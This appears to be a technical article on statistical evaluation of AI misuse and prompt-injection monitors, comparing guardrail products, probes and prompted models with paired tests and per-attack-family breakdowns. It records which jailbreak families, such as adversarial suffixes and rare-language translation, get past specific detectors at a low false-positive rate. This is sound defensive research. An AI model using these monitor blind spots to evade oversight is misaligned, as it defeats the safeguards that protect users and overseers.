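|---|---|---|
| TPR at its default threshold | 58% | 85% |
| Accuracy at its default threshold, balanced test set | 79% | 88% |
| TPR when both have an FPR of 1% | 83% | 50% |
| TPR when both have an FPR of 10% | 98% | 85% |

The careful monitor catches more attacks than the eager one at every FPR that both can reach, so its ROC curve is higher everywhere. The eager monitor has higher TPR and accuracy only because the two were compared at their default thresholds.

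To match two detectors, the evaluator adjusts their thresholds until both flag the same share of the same benign test prompts. Giving both the same target FPR on a calibration set isn't enough, because their actual FPRs can differ greatly, as they did in the study by Guan's group with 51 safe responses. Setting the thresholds on the test prompts is acceptable here because both detectors get the same small advantage. It is a problem only if the evaluator then claims that the FPR will hold on other data.

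A product that returns only a verdict has no adjustable threshold, so the other detector's threshold has to be set to match the product's FPR. Two detectors that both return only verdicts can sometimes still be compared at the same FPR, by randomly flagging some of the prompts that one of them passed. In the jailbreak test of BELLS-O, the commercial detector Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate, 95.3%, but its FPR was 81.9%. GPT-5.2 detected 90.5% with an FPR of 15.9%. If an operator also flagged a random 78% of the prompts that GPT-5.2 had passed, the FPR would rise to about 82%, roughly the same as Lakera Guard's, and the detection rate would rise to about 98%, higher than Lakera Guard's.

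One setting can move a product far in a ranking. Qwen3Guard, for example, sorts prompts into "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe". Counting "controversial" as harmful gave it a detection rate of 94.9% on direct harmful requests, the highest of 24 systems. Counting only "unsafe" would have given 82.3%, which would put it seventeenth if the others kept their settings. Counting "controversial" as harmful produced no false alerts on 300 benign prompts, but the test set deliberately left out borderline prompts, where this setting would be expected to produce them.

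### Paired comparisons

Once the terms are equal, the evaluator still has to check that a difference isn't noise. Detectors tend to miss many of the same difficult attacks, and a comparison can take advantage of this. Suppose an old and a new monitor, matched at the same FPR, see the same 1,000 attacks:

| | New monitor catches | New monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old monitor catches | 780 | 20 |
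| Old monitor misses | 50 | 150 |

The TPRs are 80% and 83%. If the two figures came from separate samples of 1,000 attacks, the difference of 3 points would have a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 6.4, and the new monitor might be no better. But the 930 attacks on which the monitors agree say nothing about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 70:

(50 − 20)² / (50 + 20) = 12.9

A value above 3.84 occurs by chance only 5% of the time, so the improvement is clear. The paired interval runs from 1.4 to 4.6 points.

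In BELLS-O, PolyGuard-Qwen and Ministral 3B both detected 92.9% of direct harmful requests, 2 percentage points less than Qwen3Guard. Waibl and colleagues found that PolyGuard was significantly worse than Qwen3Guard but that Ministral was not. Since the gaps are equal, the results can differ only because Ministral disagreed with Qwen3Guard on more prompts, which makes the same gap less certain. The researchers also made the tests stricter by dividing the usual 5% significance threshold by ten, because comparing five systems makes ten pairs. At that level, a gap of 22 prompts is significant under the plain test only if the two systems disagree on about 61 prompts or fewer.

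For the TPR at a fixed FPR, the bootstrap is more convenient. The evaluator draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, and keeps both detectors' scores for each prompt drawn to preserve the pairing. The evaluator must then reset both thresholds on the drawn benign prompts, because the threshold is also a source of noise, and record the difference in TPR. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded differences is the interval.

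All of this assumes that the prompts are independent. If the 1,000 attacks above are 50 requests with 20 rewordings each, a monitor that misses one wording of a request will often miss the others. The variance grows by a factor of about

1 + (k − 1) · ρ

where k is the number of prompts per request and ρ is the correlation, within a request, of the difference between the detectors. With k = 20 and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 6.7, and the interval widens from 1.4 to 4.6 points to −1.2 to 7.2. The remedy is to resample whole clusters, which here means drawing 50 requests with replacement and taking all 20 rewordings of each.

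Benchmarks built from rewordings can have far fewer independent examples than prompts. One part of the jailbreak test in BELLS-O has 9,069 prompts, which a program made from ten harmful requests and one benign one. Because every benign prompt in that part is built around the same sentence, an unlucky choice of sentence would distort the measured FPR for every monitor. The researchers widened their intervals for detection to allow for shared requests, but did not widen those for the FPR on the benign prompts, which they warn are optimistic.

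For AUROC there is an exact formula for the paired case, known as DeLong's test after the biostatistician Elizabeth DeLong. For each attack, compute the share of benign inputs that it outscores under detector A, and subtract the same share under detector B. Call this difference D. For each benign input, compute the share of attacks that outscore it under A, subtract the share under B, and call the result E. The averages of D and of E both equal the difference in AUROC, and with m attacks and n benign inputs its estimated variance is

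Var(D)/m + Var(E)/n

Dividing the difference in AUROC by the square root of this variance gives a z-score, and a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Pairing makes small differences much easier to detect. Suppose two detectors have AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.96, each measured on 500 attacks and 500 benign inputs. If the samples are separate, the difference has a standard error of about 0.010 and is not significant. If both detectors score the same inputs and the two estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error is about 0.004 and the difference is significant. DeLong's test treats every input as independent, so the cluster bootstrap is safer for clustered prompts. The DeLong test also compares only the whole area, not the TPR at a low FPR.

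### Commercial guardrails against a simple question

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) makes the best-known argument for the last baseline in the table. It introduces BELLS, a benchmark with 330 harmful, 330 borderline and 330 benign prompts, and more than 5,000 jailbreak prompts made by rewriting such prompts. The paper tests five specialised products and six general models. The general models received a short instruction to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one.

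The BELLS score combines the detection rate on jailbreaks, the detection rate on direct requests and the FPR on direct benign prompts:

score = ¼ · (jailbreak detection) + ¼ · (direct detection) + ½ · (1 − FPR)

| Monitor | FPR | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, simply asked | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Grok 2, simply asked | 7.2% | 0.896 |
| DeepSeek V3, simply asked | 0.7% | 0.839 |
| Mistral Large, simply asked | 10.6% | 0.825 |
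| NeMo (NVIDIA) | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard (ProtectAI) | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 0.6% | 0.646 |

All six general models scored above all five products. GPT-4's lead is clear, but Mistral Large, the weakest general model, beat NeMo by only 0.005, far less than the error margin on either score. NeMo is also a prompted general model, because it runs on GPT-3.5 with a more elaborate instruction. GPT-4's lead over NeMo therefore supports the main argument of Mariaccia and colleagues, that the underlying model's ability matters more than specialised design.

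However, the comparison was not on equal terms, because every system ran at its default setting and the FPRs ranged from 0% to 18.9%. If we average the two detection rates into one TPR, the score is ½ · (1 + TPR − FPR), which is the accuracy on a balanced test set. The eager monitor beat the careful one on this same measure. Grok 2 ranks above DeepSeek V3 because it detects more, but at these operating points DeepSeek V3 raises about eight times as many true alerts per false one. That ratio is uncertain, because DeepSeek V3's FPR of 0.7% on 330 benign prompts is only about two false alerts.

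The products were also designed for different purposes. LLM Guard caught about 80% of the jailbreaks and almost none of the direct requests. The published table appears to have these two columns swapped, judging by its breakdown of direct requests by type of harm. LLM Guard looks for jailbreak techniques, so it wasn't designed to catch blunt harmful questions. Mariaccia and colleagues reply that a filter against misuse has to handle every kind of threat. Testing on every kind is a fair way to judge whether one such product is sufficient protection, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the product does its own job. GPT-4 may also have had a small advantage because it supplied the initial labels, although people then reviewed the harmful and borderline ones.

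BELLS-O, the successor, included general models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it tested nearly every specialised product only on its intended task. Its conclusion differed from the earlier one. Qwen3Guard detected 94.9% of direct harmful requests with no false alerts, and the best general model, gpt-oss-120b, detected 93.5% with an FPR of 0.3%. The difference was not significant, but the specialised systems were about five times faster at the median.

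The choice of products explains at least part of why guard models appear to have caught up with general models between the 2025 and 2026 studies. The stronger guard models in the 2026 study were not in the earlier one. Llama Guard 4, which appears in both, detected fewer direct requests than any general model in 2025, and its 2026 rate of 70.4% was still lower than those of all but two general models.

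The general models also did better on jailbreaks, with a median FPR of 14.2% on harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, against 50.4% for the specialised detectors. An operator who considers any jailbreak wrapper suspicious would not count all of those alerts as errors. The order reversed on prompt injection, where PIGuard, a specialised detector, caught 92.1% of injections with an FPR of 0.3%, and no general model caught more than 69.2%. But the general models had been prompted to detect harmful text, not injections, so they were doing a different task from PIGuard.

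None of the researchers behind BELLS-O works for a company that sells guardrails. By contrast, Waibl and colleagues point out that another comparison, the AI Guardrails Index, comes from a vendor whose own products lead most of its categories.

### Cheap monitors with the same training data

Anthropic's comparison of low-compute monitors controls the training data much better. Cunningham and colleagues trained every classifier for one pass over the same roughly 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were attempts to get help with biological weapons. The baselines were four smaller language models from the same family, which they call L, M, S and XS. The new methods reuse the computation of the large model they protect, either through a probe or by retraining only its last layer.

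| Classifier | Extra compute, share of the large model | Performance on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| L | 25% | |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% (illustrative) | About the same as L |
| M | 9% | |
| Probe with a question appended | 3% | Between M and S |
| Probe with a moving average over tokens | 0.1% (illustrative) | Between M and S |
| S | 2% | |
| XS | 0.6% | |
| Probe on the mean over tokens | 0.1% (illustrative) | Below XS |

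The two probes that use the least compute differ only in how they combine the tokens. Averaging over the whole prompt dilutes the effect of a dangerous sentence in a long text, while the moving average keeps the highest local score. A baseline described only as "a linear probe" could therefore be one that outperforms model S or one that does worse than XS.

The researchers measured performance by log-space AUROC, averaged over three random orderings of the training data. Repeating the training matters because the order alone changes the result. When they retrained 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one, they found no clear trend, and any improvement was within the noise between runs. Classifiers with one retrained layer had a much higher loss on the training distribution than fully trained models that did equally well on the test. Someone choosing between the methods by validation loss would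 therefore have rejected the one-layer classifiers, even though they performed as well with less compute.

Anthropic has an interest in cheap monitors, since it pays for the compute, and it evaluated its own models. But the article acknowledges two ways the comparison might favor the new methods. Longer training would probably have improved the small models, and under direct attack, a probe inside the attacked model might be easier to fool than a separate classifier.

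### Gemini probes against Gemini itself

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared probes with the strongest baseline in the table, a capable model prompted to detect the same thing, in this case requests for help with cyberattacks. Some of their test sets hide the request in prompts of hundreds of thousands of tokens, although nearly all the probes were trained only on short prompts. The test error below is the weighted error from the previous section.

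| Classifier | Test error | Long-prompt attacks missed | FPR on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked | 2.04% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked | 2.21% | 13.4% | 0.2% |
| Selected new probe | 2.64% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, earlier design | 3.53% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, asked | 3.71% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 6.18% | 99.1% | 0.5% |

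The new probe scores short windows of text and keeps the highest score. It beats the older probes mainly because they fail almost completely on long prompts. Beating the mean probe therefore shows that the new design handles long prompts, and the gain would have been much smaller on a test set of short ones.

According to the paper's text, one variant of the probe outperforms all the language models, but in the paper's own table that variant has an error of 2.50%, slightly worse than both Flash and Pro. The case for the probes on cost is more convincing, because they are over 10,000 times cheaper to run than the language models.

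The probes also received more tuning than the language models. The researchers trained each probe design from 100 random starting points, kept the run with the lowest validation error and set its threshold to minimise the weighted error. The language models gave a plain verdict in response to a fixed instruction, and the researchers tried eight other instructions without much improvement. Keeping the best of 100 runs lowered the probes' test error by 0.8 points on average and 0.3 points at the median, which is small compared with the difference between designs. However, the gap between the selected probe and Flash is also small, at 0.6 points, which is less than the average reduction but twice the median one.

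One study compared probes by resampling the training runs. The selected probe beat the mean probe in every resample, but it beat a design found by an automated search in only 51%, which is effectively a tie. Resampling the runs accounts for chance variation in training, but an evaluator would also have to resample the prompts to account for chance in which ones ended up in the test sets.

A combination of two monitors should be compared with the better of the two. The cascade of the probe and Flash from the previous section beat this baseline, though with wide error bars, and could outperform Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. Tillman and Mossing fed a probe's score and the model's own yes-or-no answer into one classifier, which did only about as well as the better of the two.

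### A suffix that says nothing

Tillman and Mossing found that a probe works better when the monitor first prompts the model with a question about the text. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tried to find out why. Their monitor adds a short suffix after the user's prompt, reads the activations at the suffix's last token, and then discards the suffix, so the model's answer to the user doesn't change. One suffix is an instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign. Any benefit might come from the instruction, or just from giving the model a few more tokens to process the prompt.

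They therefore compared several suffixes of similar length. An off-topic suffix states that the ocean covers most of the planet. A neutral suffix asks the model to read the message carefully. Another asks for a classification as "A" or "B" without saying what the letters mean. They used three models and left-out datasets, so the probe never trained on the dataset that supplied the attacks. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in points, compared with no suffix:

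| Suffix | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Neutral | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| "A" or "B" | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| "Malicious" or "benign" | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The study could have reported a gain of up to 4 points by using no suffix as the baseline, but David and Fomin argue that the neutral suffix is the right baseline for the effect of asking for a classification. The two classification suffixes beat the neutral one in 38 of 52 comparisons, which David and Fomin report as highly significant (p = 0.0006). But the 52 comparisons aren't independent, because each dataset appears twice for each model, once for each classification suffix. With only the "malicious" or "benign" suffix, there are 19 wins in 26 comparisons, and the p-value is about 0.03. Fifteen of those wins came from the 17 comparisons on Llama and Gemma, and the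 other four came from the nine on Qwen.

The neutral suffix is sometimes the easier baseline to beat. On one dataset it lowered Llama's AUROC from 82.8 to 63.4, and the study doesn't explain why. The classification suffix scored 83.9 there, 20.5 points above the neutral suffix but only 1.1 above no suffix. That dataset alone raises the average gain over the neutral suffix to 4.3 points, while the median gain is 1.8. Reporting both baselines for each dataset, as the paper does, makes this outlier visible.

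For probes that read all the tokens instead of only the last one, the choice of baseline changes the conclusion. The paper reports that a suffix improved 92% of the combinations it tested, but that figure includes the off-topic and neutral suffixes. Averaged over 24 combinations of model, layer and probe, its full results show a gain of 1.25 points for the suffix that asks for a "malicious" or "benign" classification, 1.18 for the neutral suffix and 0.92 for the off-topic one, a fact about the ocean. The classification suffix did better than the neutral one in only 9 of the 24 combinations. About three quarters of its average gain comes from adding any text at all, and asking for a classification adds almost nothing beyond what the neutral suffix achieves.

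The suffix's wording affects the TPR at a low FPR more than it affects AUROC. On Llama, the "A" or "B" suffix and the "malicious" or "benign" suffix had almost the same AUROC. But at an FPR of 1%, the "A" or "B" suffix lowered the average TPR by 8 points, while the "malicious" or "benign" suffix raised it by 20. On Gemma, the "A" or "B" suffix raised the TPR by 17 points, and the "malicious" or "benign" suffix raised it by 24.

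Both researchers work for Zenity, a security vendor, and Fomin also wrote *When Benchmarks Lie*, the source of the first section's poor results for Deepset's and ProtectAI's classifiers. A vendor has reason to favour findings that make its own approach look good, but this paper includes the per-dataset results and neutral baseline that readers need to scale down its headline claim.

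## Results by attack family and by kind of benign input

A test set usually mixes several kinds of attack and several kinds of benign input. The overall TPR is an average over all the attacks and the overall FPR is an average over all the benign inputs, so both depend on how many examples of each kind the evaluator collected.

### Three ways to average

Suppose a monitor gives these results on 1,000 attacks from four families:

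| Attack family | Prompts | Caught | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 500 | 480 | 96% |
| Polite paraphrase | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| Odd-looking suffix | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| Rare language | 50 | 0 | 0% |

The pooled TPR weights every prompt equally, so it is 87% (870 out of 1,000) even though the monitor misses every attack in a rare language. If the test set had 500 rare-language prompts and 50 role-play prompts, instead of the reverse, the same monitor at the same threshold would have a pooled TPR of 44%.

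Averaging the four TPRs with equal weight gives 66.5%, however many prompts each family has. But the result depends on how the evaluator divides attacks into families. Splitting the role-play prompts into three families with the same TPR would raise the average to 76%. In the *Beyond AUROC* test set, for example, three of the twelve families use the same persuasive paraphrasing method with different language models. Together they contain only 100 prompts, but they get a quarter of the weight in an equally weighted average.

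The TPR on the worst family, 0% here, matters most against an attacker who can try several methods and keep the one that works. It is the noisiest of the three summaries, and it is biased downward because the lowest of several noisy measurements tends to fall below the true value. If a monitor had a true TPR of 80% on each of twelve families and the evaluator tested 50 prompts from each, the worst measured TPR would average about 70%.

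### One benign pool for every family

AUROCs for different attack families are comparable only if the benign prompts are the same. The Gaussian monitor's AUROC would fall from 0.95 to 0.83 if an evaluator tested the same attacks against benign prompts that scored one standard deviation higher. An evaluator who gave each family its own benign prompts could therefore mistake a difficult set of benign prompts for a difficult attack family.

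Using the same benign pool for every family removes this problem. A family's AUROC is then the average share of the pool that its attacks outscore, so differences between families come only from the attacks. The pooled AUROC becomes the average of the family AUROCs, weighted by the number of prompts in each family, so a large, easy family can hide poor results on a small, hard one, as it can with the TPR.

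In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) developed this kind of comparison for classifiers of toxic online comments. They used it to test whether the classifiers gave unfairly high scores to harmless comments that mention an identity such as "gay" or "muslim". Two of their measures apply directly to monitors. One compares the positives from a single group with the negatives from all other groups. For a monitor, this means comparing one attack family with the shared benign pool, and a low value suggests missed attacks. The other compares the negatives from a single group with the positives from all other groups, for example harmless security questions with all attacks, and a low value suggests false alerts. Because one side of each comparison comes entirely from one group, larger groups can't mask that group's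 errors. Both measures are still AUROCs, however, so they give little information about performance at a low FPR.

### Twelve attack families

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* reports that its detector, MTK, had a mean AUROC of 0.94 over ten attacks on Llama-2, and cites the low standard deviation, about 0.015, as evidence that MTK generalises well. Tehabsim and colleagues also found fairly even AUROCs on Llama-2, from 0.895 to 0.981. But when the threshold was set to give a 5% FPR on real users' prompts, MTK's TPR ranged from 3.4% to 96.3%.

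Each cell below gives the AUROC followed by the TPR. SAA is one of the suffix-based families, and AutoDAN and DrAttack are two other published methods.

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0.942, 11.4% | 0.918, 0.2% | 0.981, 100% | 0.850, 2.6% |
| Zulu translation | 0.902, 3.4% | 0.975, 75.2% | 0.958, 68.8% | 0.866, 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 0.969, 93.6% | 0.984, 95.6% | 0.925, 10.8% | 0.961, 74.4% |
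| DrAttack | 0.922, 58.4% | 0.960, 86.2% | 0.928, 12.4% | 0.957, 78.8% |
| Mean of all twelve | 0.935, 57.0% | 0.962, 74.2% | 0.943, 60.8% | 0.912, 55.4% |

On Llama-3, the pooled TPR is 75%, almost the same as the equally weighted mean, but MTK caught only one of the 500 SAA prompts.

Those 500 prompts all contain the same harmful request and differ mainly in their suffixes, so MTK might have had trouble with that one request. To check, Tehabsim's group built 850 SAA prompts with different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of them on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna, much the same as before. Removing the suffix raised the TPR to 93.5% on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3, so the suffix caused most of the misses on those two models. The group didn't re-optimise the suffixes for the new requests, so the test measures detection and doesn't establish that these prompts would succeed as attacks.

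The other detectors had similar gaps between AUROC and TPR. Of the 16 pairs of internal detector and model, 11 had at least one attack family of 50 or more prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.85 and a TPR below 20%. Without SAA, nine pairs still had such a family, and Zulu was one in eight of those pairs.

### Ranking failures and operating-point failures

In a ranking failure, an attack family's prompts score no higher than many benign prompts, so its AUROC is low and moving the threshold doesn't help. HiddenDetect on Llama-3 had an AUROC of 0.09 on SAA, so an SAA prompt scored below 91% of the benign prompts on average.

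In an operating-point failure, the attack family outscores most benign prompts but not the few that determine the threshold. This happened with MTK on Llama-2. As the realised FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, its TPR on SAA rose from 11.4% to 100%, because the SAA prompts have very similar scores and cross the threshold almost together. A monitor with the same AUROC, but with Gaussian benign and attack scores of equal variance, would have caught about 73% of them at an FPR of 5.4%. A slightly different calibration sample could therefore have changed MTK's TPR completely, whereas the miss on Llama-3 was more stable.

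An operator can fix MTK's failure on Llama-2 by accepting an FPR of 7.6%, but not if the FPR has to stay within 1%. MTK on Llama-3 had the highest mean AUROC of any detector in the study, 0.962, but at a 1% FPR it caught 17.4% of attacks on average over the families. The linear probe on the same model had a lower mean AUROC, 0.938, but caught 41.6% at that FPR, the highest average in the study.

The windowed-perplexity baseline worked best against the SAA family, but an evaluator who ranked detectors by mean AUROC would have discarded it, because its mean was between 0.52 and 0.60, hardly better than chance. Even with a 1% budget, it caught every SAA prompt on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, where no internal detector caught more than 0.2%. On Vicuna, it caught 25%.

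An operator could run perplexity alongside MTK and raise an alert when either score passes its threshold. The TPR on each family would then be at least as high as the better detector's. The FPR could be as high as the sum of the two detectors' FPRs, so the operator would have to set both thresholds to keep the combined FPR within the allowed limit.

Detectors of prompt injection also miss different attacks. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen released detectors and two prompted language models on BIPIA, a benchmark with instructions planted in emails, tables and programming answers. At an FPR of 1%, the detector Sheltron caught 87% of the injections that change how the model answers the user's own question, but only 16% of one group of code attacks. A prompted Qwen2.5-7B caught 61% of that code group and 1% of the injections that change the answer. Its prompt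 covered only unwanted actions, so different wording might have narrowed the gap.

The attacks that were hardest to detect contain instructions for the model to do some harmless task unrelated to the user's request. PIGuard caught 93% of these, Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, and no other monitor caught more than 20%. PIGuard's training data included BIPIA inputs, which probably explains why it did so much better.

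### Changing the reference examples

Tehabsim's group tested what would happen if MTK's bank of stored examples included some from the attack family it missed. They replaced 200 of the 800 malicious examples with SAA-style prompts that didn't appear in the test set, refitted the outlier detector and reset the threshold to give an FPR of 5%. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts from the same source as the originals. Each TPR below is an average over three banks.

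| Model | SAA, control bank | SAA, SAA-style bank | Other families, control bank | Other families, SAA-style bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

The new examples fixed the SAA failure on Llama-3 and Vicuna but lowered the average TPR on the other eleven families by 6 to 7 points. On Mistral, they did not improve detection of SAA and eliminated most of the detection of the other families. A developer who retested only SAA would have missed these losses.

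MTK's features depend on how many malicious examples are closer to a prompt than its benign neighbours, which helps explain the improvement. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, SAA prompts had even fewer such examples than ordinary benign prompts did. Adding SAA-style examples to the malicious half of the bank gives these prompts malicious neighbours, which presumably makes them easier to distinguish from benign prompts. The experiment didn't isolate why results for the other attack families got worse.

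Random changes to the bank can matter as much as deliberate ones. When Tehabsim and colleagues kept the test prompts fixed and redrew only the bank, MTK's TPR on SAA with Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%, and the median over 50 seeds was 30%. The 100% in the earlier table comes from the random seed in the released configuration. Ranked by mean AUROC, the released seed came first on three models and second on Llama-2, so results from that configuration are close to a best case. The researchers draw no conclusion about how the seeds were chosen, but four arbitrary seeds would almost never all rank so high.

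### Small families and untested ones

One of the paraphrasing families has only 19 prompts. MTK caught 14 of them on Llama-2, a TPR of 74% with a 95% interval from 51% to 88%. With 500 independent prompts, the interval would extend only about 4 points either way. Several other families have between 37 and 50 prompts, so modest differences between them mean little. Even a monitor that catches none of 20 prompts could have a true TPR of up to 14%. The 500 SAA prompts all share one request, so they provide less information than 500 independent prompts would.

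Reporting results for many families raises the chance of a false discovery. If an evaluator compares two equally good monitors on twelve independent families at the 5% significance level, there is a 46% chance that at least one family shows a significant difference. Dividing the level by twelve brings that chance below 5%. An evaluator who wants to claim that *every* family has a TPR above, say, 50% doesn't need this correction, because the claim requires all twelve tests to succeed. An evaluator who singles out the worst family after seeing the results should measure it again on fresh prompts, since its first measured TPR is probably too low.

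These intervals apply only to more prompts from the same families. Tehabsim and colleagues acknowledge that theirs don't measure performance on new kinds of jailbreak. We can roughly estimate that performance by treating the twelve families as a random sample. MTK's TPRs on Llama-2 have a mean of 57% and a standard deviation of 31 points, so a 95% prediction interval for a thirteenth family runs from 0% to 100%. A monitor that caught all twelve families could still miss up to 22% of the families in the population they came from. Both calculations are optimistic, because attackers don't pick methods at random and have an incentive to develop ones that current monitors miss.

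### Benign inputs from different sources

A pooled FPR can hide equally large differences between kinds of benign input. In Liu's tests, ProtectAI's second classifier had an FPR of 3.8% on ordinary text, the average of 0.5% on web pages, 1.2% on business emails and 9.8% on the documentation pages of software projects. On the harmless output of an agent's tools, its FPR was 30.1% in one simulated environment and 66.9% in another. The flagged outputs contained no instructions. A typical example was a message confirming a password change, which PIGuard scored at 1.00. Liu also found that flagging 30.1% of outputs would have stopped 69.1% of tasks, since a single false alert can stop a task.

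Fine-tuning can raise a detector's FPR on just one source of benign text. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), fine-tuning Meta's Prompt Guard 2 raised its FPR on harmless Wikipedia text from 0% to 47%, while the rate on every other source stayed at or below 3%. As its FPR on Wikipedia text rose, the detector also caught more attacks hidden in that text, so it may have learned to flag Wikipedia text whether or not it contained an attack.

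Several public test sets consist entirely of hard benign inputs. XSTest contains questions with alarming words in innocent contexts, such as how to kill a computer process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports an FPR of 4.8% for its own guardrail on that set. NotInject sorts harmless prompts by how many words typical of injections they contain. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard model Granite flagged 2 of 113 prompts with one such word (1.8%) and 12 of 113 with three (10.6%). With so few flagged prompts, the trend is plausible but the size of the increase is uncertain. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) provides more direct evidence that the words themselves matter. In the defences it tested, inserting a single trigger word into harmless text raised refusal rates by 40% to 50%, but inserting a matched control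 word did not.

A detector's good result on hard benign inputs can also depend on having similar inputs in its training or reference data. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* tested eight detectors on harmless prompts from OR-Bench, with thresholds set for an FPR of 5% on ordinary prompts. SelfDefend flagged 55% of the OR-Bench prompts and HSF 32%, while MTK flagged only 2%, a lower rate than on ordinary prompts. But a quarter of MTK's benign reference examples came from prompts of this kind. To make the comparison fairer, the paper added OR-Bench prompts to the other detectors' training data. This halved SelfDefend's FPR without lowering its TPR, but most of the others caught fewer attacks as well as flagging fewer hard benign prompts.

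### A high F1 and a third of harmless security questions

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) examined this problem in more detail for prompt-injection detectors, using 1,472 hard benign prompts. Shire and Kim wrote 600 of these themselves, on subjects such as guardrail design and attack analysis. They took the other 872 from three public collections of instructions and conversations, filtered for topics such as security and system prompts. Attacks mislabelled as benign would inflate the FPR, so two people independently checked a sample of 200 prompts. The first confirmed 197 as benign, and the second agreed with the first on all but one of the 200.

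On the ordinary test set, the researchers' best detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, had an F1 of 0.988 and flagged 1.2% of the benign prompts. It flagged 31.4% of the external security-related prompts and 48.1% of the curated ones that the researchers wrote. They also trained a smaller neural model (DistilBERT) and a classifier based on word counts, which both flagged over 40% of the external prompts.

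Shire and Kim tried thresholds across the whole range to see whether any would give an F1 of at least 0.95 and an FPR of at most 10% on the external prompts. No threshold achieved both for any detector in any of five training runs. Among thresholds that met the F1 target, the lowest average FPR was 22.6% for DeBERTa, 27.7% for DistilBERT and 24.1% for the word-count model. In one run, DeBERTa gave 32% of the hard benign prompts a probability of injection above 0.9, so a threshold high enough to let these prompts through would also miss many attacks.

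The result depends on how strict the F1 target is. An F1 of 0.95 requires a TPR of at least 90.5%, even with no false alerts. If an operator could accept a TPR of about 79%, DistilBERT's FPR on all the hard benign prompts could fall to 5%, but only with a threshold chosen on those same prompts.

Whether a breakdown of results reveals a weakness depends on how the evaluator divides the attacks. DistilBERT caught at least 96% of each of six types of injection, such as role-play and encoded text. But when another language model wrote injections in the vocabulary of four fields, DistilBERT caught over 99% of those about medicine, law and finance and only 43.5% of those about computer code.

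Shire and Kim emphasize that their hard benign prompts are a stress set and don't estimate the FPR in deployment. The overall FPR depends on how common such prompts are. If they make up 1% of harmless traffic, and DeBERTa flags them at the same rate as the external ones and the rest at the same rate as harmless prompts in the ordinary test set, its overall FPR would be about 1.5%. On a service for software developers where they make up 20%, it would be about 7.3%, and nearly all false alerts would fall on people asking about security.

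### Extra training examples

The obvious remedy is to train the detector on hard benign prompts. Shire and Kim added 419 curated examples, none of which appeared in the test sets, and retrained both neural models five times. The table gives average results at a fixed threshold.

| | DeBERTa, before | DeBERTa, after | DistilBERT, before | DistilBERT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, ordinary test set | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
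| FPR, curated prompts | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| FPR, external prompts | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |
| FPR, all hard benign prompts | 38.2% | 18.4% | 47.0% | 23.6% |

The pooled FPR halved for both models, but nearly all of DeBERTa's improvement came from the curated prompts, which resemble the new training examples. Its FPR on external prompts barely changed. DistilBERT improved more on external prompts, but the improvement was not statistically significant over five training runs. Using 100, 200 or 300 examples instead of 419 made no consistent difference, so adding more of the same kind probably wouldn't help.

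The share of external prompts that DeBERTa flagged also varied by collection. It flagged 37.0% of those from LMSYS-Chat-1M (real chatbot conversations), 18.3% of those from OpenAssistant and 4.7% of those from Dolly. The benign training data included paraphrased prompts from OpenAssistant and Dolly but none from LMSYS. The form of the prompt mattered even more. The model flagged 59.1% of external prompts with an explicit instruction, such as a request to act as a certain character, and 24.7% of the rest. This difference remained within a single collection, and the collection still had an effect, though a smaller one, once the researchers accounted for form. They did not test whether training on benign prompts from the external collections would lower the FPR there.

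## When one simulation both designs and tests the detector

Shire and Kim's extra training examples helped mainly on prompts that the same people had written. The case is more extreme when a developer writes a program that generates both benign inputs and attacks, uses it to design a monitor, and reports the monitor's AUROC on fresh output from the same program. The monitor will almost certainly beat its baselines, whether or not real attacks resemble the simulated ones.

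### Why the designed detector wins

Suppose the simulator draws benign inputs from a distribution p0 and attacks from a distribution p1. The likelihood ratio p1(x)/p0(x) is high when the simulator is much more likely to produce x when simulating an attack than when simulating a benign input. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a monitor that uses this ratio as its score has the highest possible TPR at every FPR.

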